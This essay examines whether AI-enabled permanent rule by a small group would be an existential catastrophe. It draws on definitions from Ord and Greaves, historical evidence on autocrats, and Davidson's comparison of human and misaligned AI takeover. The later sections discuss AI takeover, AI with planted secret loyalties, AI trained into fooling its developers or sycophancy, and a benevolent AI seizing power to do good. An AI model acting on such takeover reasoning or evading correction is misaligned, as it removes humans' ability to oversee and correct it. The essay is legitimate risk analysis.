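The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Aird 2020, *What is existential security?*). Besides extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He sorts dystopias by who wants them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the world it wants on everyone else, as in most tyrannies. In a desired dystopia, people are content with a world that falls far short of what they could have had. A rich population that never misses its lost vote might be living in a desired dystopia, although its world would be "terrible"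 only compared with a much better future.

Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, which makes them hard to apply when there is a small chance of recovery. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, but if people do escape, the loss was not permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

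Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes this more precise by using extinction as the yardstick:

Share of value lost = (expected value before − expected value after) ÷ (expected value before − expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once)

An event is an existential catastrophe if this share is large. Greaves suggests 90% as a threshold, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Much of the disagreement about despotism is over shares between those two figures.

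Lock-in is different from existential catastrophe. Finnveden, one of Davidson's co-authors on *AI-Enabled Coups*, counts a feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. Something good, such as a good constitution, could also be locked in. A locked-in regime is an existential catastrophe only if it also destroys most of the value the future would have had.

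Lock-in can also go unnoticed. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, though only the ruler's inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. If they learned the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, but the discovery would not have made the future any worse. Greaves therefore prefers to count only the losses that an event causes, which dates the catastrophe to the takeover, even though people living under the regime might never know it had happened.

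### The argument

The case for treating permanent rule by a few as an existential catastrophe has three premises:

1. The regime could last for as long as humanity does.
2. It would close off most of the value that the future could otherwise have had.
3. Losing that value would be comparable to extinction.

### Could a regime last indefinitely?

No past regime has lasted forever, but most ended for reasons that AI might remove. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that a regime could last. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The paper assumes that developers can align the AI and that no rival is strong enough to destroy the institution.

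A ruler's death would matter less if AI systems kept governing by his values. Human successors reinterpret the values they inherit, but computers can store many copies of the same goals and compare them to detect errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two are corrupted is only about 0.03%, and more copies would reduce it further. This protects against accidental damage, but not against a mistake that was in the goals from the start.

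80,000 Hours points out that strikes and revolts would lose their power once AI had replaced workers and soldiers. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies.

One objection is that even a very stable regime would eventually fail. If it had a 1% chance of collapsing each century, it would last 10,000 years on average and would have practically no chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to stay below about 0.007% per century. Aird explains that Ord's argument about human survival has the same structure. A low but steady yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, so lasting safety requires a risk that is extremely low or keeps falling. A dictatorship would need its risk of collapse to meet a similar condition.

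A regime can be an existential catastrophe without lasting forever, if it lasts until humanity has no chance of recovering. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a world government that prevents all rebellion for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They place the existential catastrophe at the takeover, because after that it was only a matter of time before some disaster killed everyone.

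The regime's goals might also drift. An instruction to protect the nation means little once there are no nations, so some person or machine would have to interpret it. The regime could keep a simulation of the ruler's brain and consult a fresh copy each time, but nobody has the technology to do this, and the copies might change their minds when they learned what had happened since. A group of rulers would also have to resolve their disputes for millions of years without one faction destroying the arrangement.

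Another objection is that such rule would not be permanent. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Even if that estimate is right, a billion years is far longer than humans have existed, and most people would regard a regime that lasted that long as effectively permanent.

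Advanced technology would plausibly allow a few people to rule permanently. It is much less certain that anyone would succeed in building such a regime at the first attempt, before rivals or subordinates could interfere. Someone who doubts that they would succeed can still think a takeover would be terrible, but should give it less weight as an existential catastrophe.

### Would it close off most of the future?

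A cruel and permanent world tyranny would clearly destroy most of the future's value. History can partly answer how cruel rulers tend to be when nobody can stop them. Milder regimes are a better test of whether permanent rule by a few is an existential catastrophe, because they show how much of the loss comes from concentrated power itself rather than from cruelty.

Suppose a benevolent dictator ends poverty and disease, lets people live as they like, and makes only the largest decisions himself, such as how to settle space and what rights to give digital minds. 80,000 Hours worries that a narrower set of values would shape such a future, and that the ruler might impose his current worldview without ever questioning it. It compares this to making the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians permanent policy. But it accepts that a ruler who cared about getting things right might encourage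 more moral reflection than a competitive world would, even if that reflection drew on fewer perspectives.

The size of the loss depends on how well a free society would have decided. Suppose a future that gets the largest decisions right is worth 100 and one that gets them wrong is worth 20. If a dictator has a 30% chance of getting them right, his rule has an expected value of 44, which is 56% less than a perfect future. But if a free society would have had only a 60% chance, its expected value would have been 68, and the takeover loses about 35% of that. Bostrom and Ord speak of lost potential, which suggests a comparison with the perfect future, while Greaves uses expected value, which requires a comparison with the free society. She suggests that the two approaches agree once "potential" is properly understood.

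People could also be rich but powerless under a ruler who doesn't care about them and provides for everyone simply because AI has made it cheap. 80,000 Hours notes that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to censor or torture people, since much repression exists to protect the regime. But he would also have no reason to keep his promises once other people's interests became inconvenient. The technology that could make his rule permanent might also let him make a permanent promise, if he built AI systems that enforced it even against him. Without such a commitment, any estimate of how good or bad the regime would be has to include the chance that he stays in power but stops providing for people.

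A regime that ruled for a thousand years and then ended would be a horror for about forty generations, but it would take up only 0.1% of a million years in which humanity could otherwise flourish. If humanity then recovered fully, the regime would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's or Ord's definition, because the loss would not be permanent. It could still be one by the expected-value definition if recovery was unlikely when the regime took power. The regime might also do irreversible harm before it fell, for example by exterminating whole peoples or claiming distant star systems for its supporters in a way that later governments could not undo.

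The last case is a ruling group that eventually reflects on what it has done and shares power. Suppose the free future was worth 100, sharing power would restore all of that, and continued rule by the few would be worth 5. If p is the probability that the group shares power:

Expected value after the takeover = 100p + 5(1 − p)

If an existential catastrophe must destroy at least 50% of the future's expected value, the takeover counts as one when p, the chance that the rulers relent, is below about 47%. If the threshold is 90%, p must be below about 5%. Someone who uses the 90% threshold and thinks the rulers have a one in ten chance of relenting would therefore not count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, although it destroys 85.5% of that value.

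If the chance that the rulers would share power was low enough, the takeover was an existential catastrophe when it happened, even if they later do share it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value. If the rulers instead destroyed the last hope of escape, humanity would suffer a second existential catastrophe, because it would lose most of the remaining value.

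### Is the loss comparable to extinction?

Moral theories disagree about how bad extinction and despotism are, so changing the theory changes the assessment of both.

| Moral view | Human extinction | Permanent cruel tyranny | Permanent comfortable despotism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | An enormous loss | About as bad, or worse if most lives are miserable | Depends on how many good lives the ruler allows |
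| Person-affecting | Bad for the people alive at the time | Probably worse, if later lives are not worth living | Much less bad than extinction |
| Rights-based | A grave wrong if somebody causes it | A grave wrong in every generation | A wrong, even if everyone is comfortable |
| Democratic | Ends self-government because nobody is left | Ends self-government and abuses its subjects | Ends self-government |

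Total utilitarians judge outcomes by the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, so they consider extinction terrible mainly because it prevents vast numbers of good lives. A despot who kept ten billion happy people on Earth, when humanity could have settled a thousand similar planets, would forfeit 99.9% of the possible value. If he settled all thousand planets and kept their inhabitants equally happy, he would forfeit nothing, even though none of them could vote. A total utilitarian therefore objects to despotism only because it makes bad policies more likely.

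Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. On these views, extinction is bad mainly for those who die in it, because people who never exist miss nothing. Despotism is bad for the people alive at the takeover, but its effect on later generations is harder to judge. A takeover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two almost everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. It is hard to claim that the regime made these people worse off if their lives are worth living. But many person-affecting theories count it as a harm if their lives are so bad that they would have been better off never existing, and on those theories a cruel regime that lasted long enough could be worse than extinction.

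Greaves recognises a problem with using extinction as the yardstick. Some people doubt that extinction would be very bad, perhaps because they give priority to preventing suffering or think that humans do more harm than good to other species. Many of them would still consider a permanent totalitarian takeover a catastrophe. They need some other measure, because an outcome could be as bad as extinction without being very bad in their view.

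On rights-based views, permanent subjection wrongs each person who lives under it, regardless of total wellbeing, so these views don't need a forecast of how many people will live. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that genocide can threaten the whole species because its perpetrators try to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human. This argument could extend to a regime that permanently removed self-government. The extension is weaker for a comfortable despotism, because losing the right to vote is very different from losing one's life, and a theory of rights needs some way to weigh the two.

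Someone who thinks that legitimate power requires equal political standing would object to a benevolent dictator even if all his decisions were correct. But they can consistently believe that his rule is illegitimate and still not as bad as extinction. Most supporters of democracy would rather live under a decent autocrat than see everyone die. For them, the strongest reason to treat permanent despotism as an existential catastrophe may be that it prevents all later generations from choosing how they are governed.

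People also disagree about who should decide what counts as humanity's potential. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value builds one group's values into a concept that is supposed to concern everyone. For instance, a future in which people stay on Earth and live well looks like a catastrophe to someone who hopes to settle the galaxy, but like success to many others. The objection is especially strong when the risk is permanent rule by a few, because a small group that defined the good future for everyone and acted on that definition would be doing something close to the rule by a few that it feared.

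*Existential risk is badly named* proposes splitting the concept into extinction, collapse, flawed realisation and plateauing, because many more moral theories support concern about the first two than about the last two. That reasoning seems right for a comfortable despotism, which is about as bad as extinction only on fairly demanding views about what the future should contain. But it seems wrong for a cruel despotism, because nearly every moral theory condemns permanent tyranny over people whose lives are miserable, including some that imply there is little wrong with a painless extinction.

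### How narrow the target is

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that very good futures are a narrow target. A civilisation could be free, rich and peaceful and still lose most of its potential value through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. For example, if a future's value is the product of five factors and a civilisation scores 50% on each, it achieves only about 3% of the value of the best outcome.

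MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. In his example, the chance of survival is 80% but survivors would achieve only 10% of the best possible future, so the expected value is 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, while guaranteeing that survivors achieve the best future would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. This makes permanent rule by the wrong people look like a central danger even if nobody dies.

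People who put survival first can reply that nobody knows how to guarantee the best future, so we should compare improvements that someone could actually make. The value of the future depends on the chance of survival multiplied by the quality of what follows, so raising the chance from 80% to 88% does as much good as raising the quality from 10% to 11%. We also know far better what extinction is than what the best future would be. And survivors can correct their mistakes, unless they live under a regime that nobody can correct.

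The range of futures that achieve much of the possible value may also be wider than MacAskill thinks. If what matters most is that people are healthy, free from fear and able to pursue their own projects, a free society might achieve 80% of the possible value and a comfortable despotism 60%. The takeover would then reduce the future's value by a quarter, which is below both thresholds.

Even if the right values are rare, that does not automatically favour shared power either. Suppose any given person or group has a 5% chance of holding the right values, and value grows in proportion to the resources used well. If one ruler controls everything, the expected share of resources used well is 5%. If ten groups with independent odds each control a tenth, the expected share is still 5%, although there is a 40% chance that at least one group has the right values. Sharing power does better in this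 example only if the groups can persuade one another or strike bargains, so that those with better values influence more than their own tenth.

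## How rulers with few constraints have behaved

How bad a takeover would be depends heavily on what the new rulers do once nobody can stop them. 80,000 Hours cites the tyranny and atrocities of past rulers as a reason for concern. But even the most powerful past rulers had rivals, needed other people's labour and eventually died, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what someone with obedient AI and nothing to fear would do.

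### Economic growth under autocrats

Economic growth is a narrow measure of how well a ruler treats people, but data on it exist for many countries over many decades. Comparing growth under different leaders can mislead, because a bad economy often brings a leader down. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader.

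"Do Leaders Matter?" compared economic growth in the five years before and after national leaders died in office. Growth changed more than chance would predict when an autocrat died, but not when a democratic leader did. The sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Among autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. The effects were strongest in countries without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death.

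These results show that individual rulers matter more when they have few constraints, but not that such rulers are usually bad. Across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was close to zero. *Leader Value Added*, which estimates the contribution of every national leader since 1950, also notes that a general effect like this is weak evidence about any particular leader.

Jones and Olken also tested Lord Acton's claim that power corrupts. If autocrats get worse the longer they rule, growth should improve more after the death of one who had ruled for decades than after the death of a newer one, and it should improve less if they get better. Jones and Olken found neither pattern, though growth is too crude a measure to settle whether power changes someone's character.

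In *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, Rizio and Skali (2020) reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 and found that autocrats with unusually high growth were no more common than chance would predict, but those with unusually low growth were. Growth under the successful autocrats was no different in the five or ten years after they took office than before, so they seem to have inherited their success. Growth fell under the unsuccessful ones. In Zaire, income per person dropped by more than half during Mobutu's rule from 1965 to 1997, while he amassed a fortune of around $5 billion.

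Some autocracies have nevertheless had strong economic growth. Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, ranked 313 political regimes by growth and found 35 autocracies in the top fifth, including China after Mao and South Korea in the 1970s. Autocracies were more common than democracies at both the top and bottom of the ranking. To explain this, they built a model in which a leader decides whether to take an action that benefits everyone but requires him to give something up. Leaders who don't care about the public take it only if a group of insiders, such as senior party officials or generals, would otherwise remove them. The insiders can credibly threaten this only if they expect to stay in power under the next leader.

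China after 1976 fits Besley and Kudamatsu's model, because the Politburo gradually replaced Mao's chosen successor when it disliked his policies. Besley and Kudamatsu also find that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. In their model, the worst government is an autocracy whose leader keeps power however badly he performs, and obedient AI could make a ruler far more secure than that leader. This prediction assumes that good policy requires the ruler to sacrifice something, but very capable AI might remove almost all of that sacrifice.

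### Killings and famine

*Death by Government* (Rummel, 1994) estimates that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, with totalitarian regimes responsible for about four-fifths of these deaths and democracies for about 1%. Many historians consider Rummel's totals too high, partly because he used unreliable sources for countries that kept no trustworthy records. Even a large error would leave a wide gap between democracies and dictatorships. But a few regimes, such as Stalin's and Mao's, account for most of the deaths, so the totals reveal little about how a typical autocrat behaves.

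In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff examined civil wars and regime collapses since 1955 to see which had led to genocide or political mass murder. Such killings were about three and a half times as likely under autocracies as under democracies. They were also about two and a half times as likely where the ruling elite held an ideology that excluded some group from the society it wanted to build.

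The economist Amartya Sen argued that no independent democracy with a reasonably free press has had a major famine. Elections give governments a reason to prevent famine, and governments can learn from newspapers when one is starting. A ruler with obedient AI could find out that people were hungry without newspapers, but he would lack the reason to prevent famine that elections provide.

### Greed, ignorance and ideology in three cases

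AI might remove some of the reasons rulers have caused so much suffering, so those reasons matter as well as the totals and rates. From 1885 to 1908, King Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo Free State. He wanted money, and his agents forced people to collect rubber, took women hostage until the men met their quotas, and let soldiers cut off hands to account for the bullets they had used. Nobody had taken a census, so estimates of the population loss range from about a million to more than ten million, much of it from disease. In Belgium, where a parliament limited his power, Leopold reigned without comparable abuses.

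In China, famine killed roughly 30 million people between 1959 and 1961, although some estimates are half that and others much higher. Local officials had reported exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain on the basis of those reports and continued to export it. Mao was partly responsible for this apparent ignorance, because when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a new campaign against critics. Rummel originally left the famine out of his count because he thought Mao had not intended it. He later added 38 million deaths after concluding that Mao knew what was happening and let it continue.

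The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia from 1975 to January 1979. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died in that time, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population. The regime emptied the cities, abolished money and worked people to exhaustion on farms. It executed former officials, educated people and members of ethnic minorities, and then large numbers of its own followers. The leaders had a doctrine about what kind of people the new society should contain, and they suspected traitors and Vietnamese agents everywhere. Greed explains little of what they did, because killing doctors and engineers made the country poorer.

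| Case | Main cause of the harm | What obedient AI and secure rule might remove | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold's Congo | Greed | The need for forced labour | Indifference to the victims |
| Mao's famine | Ignorance, and punishment of those who spoke up | False reports, if the ruler wants the truth | Willingness to silence critics |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | Ideology and suspicion | Fear of invasion and revolt | The ideology |

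### Whether power changes people

Experiments can assign power at random, so they can separate the effect of power from the kind of person who seeks it. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan and colleagues, 2015), volunteers played games for money in which leaders could increase their own pay by reducing the group's total. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom to choose the payouts, did so more often. In a second experiment, more honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

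Other work suggests that the effect of power depends on the person. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

Some of the best-known findings on how power affects people have not held up. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" for two minutes changed people's hormones and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with about five times as many people and found only that the pose made them feel more powerful. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 seemed to show that students became cruel when playing guards, but later research found that the organisers had coached the guards. When Reicher and Haslam ran a similar study for the BBC without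 telling the guards how to behave, the guards were reluctant to use their power.

Bendahan's payout games are modest evidence that power makes some people more selfish. The players have little in common with a ruler whose power lasts for decades. But the leaders in these games were safe from punishment by their followers, and that safety did not make them generous. They still had a reason to take more, though, because money was scarce.

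### Who reaches the top

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that malevolent people are overrepresented among those who gain great power. By malevolence they mean a combination of psychopathy, narcissism, manipulativeness and sadism. People with these traits may want power more than others do and be more willing to lie and kill to get it. Advanced technology could let one of them rule for far longer than Hitler or Stalin did.

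Even a rare trait can become common among rulers if it helps people reach power. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to end up in control. The chance that the ruler is malevolent is then:

(0.01 × 10) ÷ (0.01 × 10 + 0.99) ≈ 9%

If malevolent people are thirty times as likely as others to end up in control, the chance that the person in control is malevolent is about 23%. Nobody has measured this multiplier, and it probably depends on how power becomes concentrated. Someone who plants a secret loyalty in an AI system and uses it to overthrow a government has gone through much stronger selection than someone who happens to be in office when AI makes the office all-powerful. Jones and Olken provide very weak evidence that the route to power matters. Individual leaders seemed to affect growth more when they had seized power in a coup, but that result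 was inconclusive.

Later work on ideological fanaticism extends the concern to people who are completely certain of a doctrine and willing to use violence for it. Some are neither selfish nor sadistic, and may treat their friends well and sacrifice a great deal for the cause, so a test for psychopathy could easily miss them. The Cambodian case suggests they can be at least as dangerous as a greedy ruler, because getting rich would not give them a reason to stop.

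### Does secure power purify?

In 2026, two members of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, debated how one person would rule with an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI). One, who writes as cousin_it, expects terrible outcomes. The other, Seth Herd, argues that "secure power probably purifies" and puts the probability of good to very good outcomes at 90% to 99%. He makes his full case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026).

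Both would prefer not to build AI that obeys a few people. Herd defends concentrated power only because he thinks giving many people AI capable of seizing power would be more dangerous. He calls an outcome good if the people living in it and most thoughtful people today would approve of it overall. That could include a happy world locked into one ruler's traditional values, so a future he counts as good could still be an existential catastrophe on some definitions.

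### Cruelty as a means to an end

Herd's argument starts from the claim that most past cruelty was a means to something else. Russian nobles exploited their serfs because they wanted income, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble faced ruin. Leopold wanted rubber and American settlers wanted land. A ruler whose AI could produce almost anything would have no need to take from anyone. (Herd says that he learned about serfdom entirely by asking AI models.)

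One commenter objected that people who hurt others for profit or pleasure are still evil. Sexual desire and the temptation to steal are common, but good people don't act on them when doing so would harm somebody. On this view, the record shows that rulers cared little about their victims, and wealth would not make them care more.

Herd replied that rulers need to care only slightly about other people. If a serf owner valued a stranger's welfare a thousandth as much as his own, he would not spend one rouble to give his serfs a hundred roubles' worth of comfort. But if a single instruction to an AI could make billions of people rich, even a ruler with that attitude would probably give it. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, this is like letting a leader choose good policy while giving up almost nothing, so that he no longer needs the threat of removal to choose it.

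This seems to be Herd's strongest argument, but it also applies to harming people the ruler slightly dislikes. If helping people takes almost none of his resources, so does harming them, and a grudge too weak to justify a war that uses many resources might be enough to justify a punishment that uses few. As cousin_it points out, the ruler may also prefer other beings to the people who already exist. He could use his spare resources to create creatures that suit him better, and the existing people could do nothing about it.

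### Security as the cure

Herd also thinks rulers have often been cruel because they were afraid. Many monarchs faced torture and death if they lost power, and so did their families. A ruler with no rivals could relax, and Herd expects most people who feel safe and happy to treat those in their power well, citing how most people treat children and pets.

Fear explains some of the killing in Cambodia, where the regime hunted for traitors as conflict with Vietnam grew, but little of what happened in the Congo. The Congolese could not threaten Leopold in Brussels, and his safety did not make him kinder. Herd would reply that Leopold still wanted money, so the Congo case tests security without abundance. Nobody has ever had both to the degree Herd imagines, so his claim is hard to refute but also lacks direct support.

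Even a ruler who is physically safe can care what people think of him. A commenter observed that many people today are safe and healthy but still worry about their reputation, and that a dictator might reshape culture to keep himself admired. Herd accepted this as a concern. He thought a ruler could most easily win approval by improving people's lives, but added that the ruler could also have the AI engineer people to admire him, which Herd said "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". Many people would consider such engineering one of the worst things a ruler could do, because its victims could no longer object.

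If several rulers compete, none of them is secure, and cousin_it expects those who spend least on ordinary people to win. Herd agrees that competition would make rulers worse, so his optimistic estimate covers only a single ruler or a small cooperative group with no serious rivals.

### Honest advice

Herd blames bad information for many of the deaths under past dictators. His example is a Soviet party chief who promised to triple meat production in the Ryazan region. He met the target by slaughtering so many animals that later production collapsed, and then killed himself. A superintelligent adviser would not make such promises and would have no career to protect.

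However, the ruler would control that adviser and could tell it to flatter him or avoid certain subjects. Rulers already prefer AI that doesn't second-guess them, according to cousin_it, who cites the US government's demands in its contract dispute with Anthropic. Mao's famine is better evidence of how a dictator would treat his own adviser, because Mao punished a senior colleague who told him the truth about it.

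Herd answers that a ruler would have to ask the AI explicitly for flattery and would remember doing so, unlike someone who deceives himself without noticing. He thinks the kind of person who seizes power would see asking for flattery as weakness. But he concedes that leaders tend to avoid people who raise uncomfortable questions, and that this may lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic.

Good advice also helps only with some kinds of mistake. Mao could have learned from it how much grain there was, and Leopold could have learned how many people were dying for his rubber. But that knowledge could not have given Leopold a reason to care if he did not already have one, and a well-informed Khmer Rouge might have found its victims more efficiently.

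### Time to reflect

Finally, Herd argues that people change their minds. He expects a ruler to live for centuries, hear criticism and discuss it with his own AI, and he thinks few people could hold a grudge that long. He expects most such rulers to end up favouring freedom and welfare for everyone while keeping large resources for their own projects.

Herd uses "purify" to mean that a person's values become more consistent, and he admits that this is very bad if those values are already mostly cruel. Consistency could also make a fanatic worse by removing the ordinary sympathies that sometimes stop people from following a doctrine to its conclusion.

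Critics doubt that comfort leads to reflection. One commenter argued that people often improve because something in their lives hurts, and imagined a three-year-old whose AI granted every wish. The child might never grow up, because growing up would require asking for difficulty. The same might be true of an adult with unlimited entertainment. A ruler might also alter his own mind in some strange way before becoming wiser, and then no longer want to improve.

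This last objection has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that each year there is a small chance *g* that the ruler permanently adopts good values and a small chance *b* that he permanently adopts bad ones. The probability that the good change comes first is approximately:

g ÷ (g + b)

If *g* is 1% and *b* is 0.25%, the probability that the good change comes first is 80%. If both are 1%, it is 50%. Waiting longer does not change that, because whichever change comes first is permanent. Centuries of reflection therefore help only if reflection makes good changes more likely than bad ones, or if the ruler avoids changes he cannot undo.

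### How much to trust the 90% to 99%

Herd's 1% to 10% risk of a very bad outcome mainly reflects the chance that a truly horrible person takes control. In the selection example above, that chance is 9% if malevolent people are ten times as likely to gain control. If there is also a 10% chance that an otherwise decent ruler locks in a harmful ideology, and a 10% chance that he cuts himself off from honest advice with terrible results, the probability of a good outcome falls to 0.91 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 74%. These numbers are invented, but several modest risks together can lower the probability well below the 90% to 99% implied by Herd's estimate. Herd says he is very uncertain and found hardly any earlier analysis to build on.

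The historical record doesn't justify near-certainty that outcomes would be terrible either. Greed and false information caused much of the worst suffering, and AI could plausibly reduce both. The remaining risks depend mostly on who the ruler is and what he believes.

Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. If each of five rulers had an independent 9% chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least three were malevolent would be about 0.6%. But conspirators choose their partners, so one ruthless member makes others more likely. One member of a group can also take over. Besley and Kudamatsu count communist Romania as a successful autocracy for the period when top party officials could still choose the leader, which ended in 1977 when Nicolae Ceausescu consolidated his personal rule.

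## Whether a human takeover would be worse than a misaligned AI takeover

Either a human takeover or a misaligned AI takeover could leave nearly everyone without a say in the future, perhaps permanently. Which is the bigger problem depends on how likely each is and how much of the future's value each would destroy.

### Finding the break-even point

The two takeovers have the same expected harm when:

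P(human takeover) × value lost in human takeover = P(AI takeover) × value lost in AI takeover

Rearranging this gives the break-even ratio:

Value lost in human takeover ÷ value lost in AI takeover = P(AI takeover) ÷ P(human takeover)

If an AI takeover is twice as likely, a human takeover has to destroy twice as much value to be an equally large problem.

On AXRP, Davidson put the chances of a US coup and of an AI takeover at about 10% each. If half of those coups led to control of the world, the chance of a human takeover would be 5%. Suppose a future in which people keep control and share it is worth 100, a future that contains nothing of value is worth 0, and a future under AI rulers is worth 20. An AI takeover would then lose 80 points. A human takeover, being half as likely, would have to lose 160 points to be as large a problem. That means a future worth −60, with so much misery that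 an empty universe would be better.

Other inputs give very different break-even points. In each row, human takeover is the larger problem if human rulers would achieve less than the figure in the last column.

| P(AI takeover) | P(human takeover) | Value under AI rulers | Break-even value under human rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | −60 |
| 10% | 5% | 70 | 40 |
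| 5% | 10% | 20 | 60 |
| 20% | 2% | 20 | −700 |

A takeover can't destroy more than all of the future's value unless it makes the future worse than an empty one. So someone who thinks AI takeover is ten times as likely as human takeover, and would destroy most of the future's value, has little reason to prioritize human takeover even if they think dictators would be worse than AI rulers, unless they expect dictators to create suffering on an enormous scale. If the two probabilities are close, or AI rulers seem fairly benign, how bad each kind of ruler would be can easily determine which risk to prioritize.

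### Davidson's argument

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares how bad the two outcomes would be, leaving aside how likely each is. He calls the piece a rough research note and ends up "leaning towards" the view that AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson starts from the claim that today's AI systems live up to human moral standards better than people do. He finds them patient, honest and unselfish, and he thinks their training explains why. Evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from subtler kinds because nobody can watch everything they do or read their thoughts. AI developers can monitor a model constantly during training and try to reward only good behaviour. The text that models first learn from contains plenty of malice, but people later rate the models' answers and favour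 kind and helpful ones. Davidson accepts that rewarding only good behaviour may get harder with superhuman AI, since developers might accidentally reward it for fooling them.

Davidson also thinks people are more likely than AI to be deliberately evil. A human ruler might torture people for pleasure or revenge, whereas developers don't want to train either motive into an AI.

Davidson's remaining premise is that an AI would be more competent than a human ruler. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so he expects it to avoid stupid and very damaging mistakes, for example in how it responds to threats. He calls this "a very big deal" but concedes that a person who followed AI advice could do equally well. The premise therefore matters only to the extent that human rulers ignore good advice, as Mao did.

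### What a takeover reveals about the ruler

Most people would never take over the world, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either, so the relevant comparison is between the average AI that would seize power and the average person who would. Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves, one showing how good he expects an AI's values to be and the other a person's. The AI curve has a higher average but is wider, because we know much less about the values of future AI than about the range of human character. A line marks how bad values would have to be for an AI or person to seize power, and only the part of each curve on the bad side of that line matters for the comparison.

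Suppose people's values average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, AI systems' values average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and any person or AI system that scores below 30 seizes power. About 2% of people and 12% of AI systems score below 30. Those people average about 26 points and those AI systems about 18. So although AI systems score 10 points higher overall, the ones that seize power score about 8 points lower than the people who do, because AI systems' scores vary more.

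But Davidson also thinks that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom and property, and only partly on their long-run goals. A benevolent AI that judged actions purely by their results might take over to do good. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept human correction and control, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

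How much a takeover lowers the chance that an AI has good values depends on how closely good values and restraint go together. Suppose developers have an 80% chance of giving an AI good values, and it would seize power 10% of the time with good values and 20% of the time with bad ones. After a takeover, there is still a 67% chance that its values are good. If an AI with good values would instead seize power only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 17%.

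The same correction could apply to people. An executive with fairly ordinary values might seize power because he fears a rival is about to do so. Davidson expects someone worse to take over, a self-obsessed person with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Like Herd, though, he thinks such a person might behave better once secure and rich. Davidson thinks looking only at those who take over counts more heavily against AI than against people, but not by enough to change his conclusion.

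### Would AI rulers want anything we value?

Davidson's essay drew a long discussion on LessWrong. One reader said its arguments led him to think, with considerable uncertainty, that a human takeover would be better in expectation than an AI takeover. Much of the disagreement was about how far chatbots' good behaviour will carry over to later systems.

Davidson himself raises the problem that future AI may do most of its later training in automated environments, where a program checks whether some code runs or a game has been won. That would reward drives such as making steady progress, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI with only these drives might use the future for something of almost no value to people. He expects developers will still train AI to be helpful, harmless and honest, so he thinks an AI that took over would waste large parts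 of the future but also create a lot of value. He suggests training an AI programmer inside a simulated company, with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grading how it treats them.

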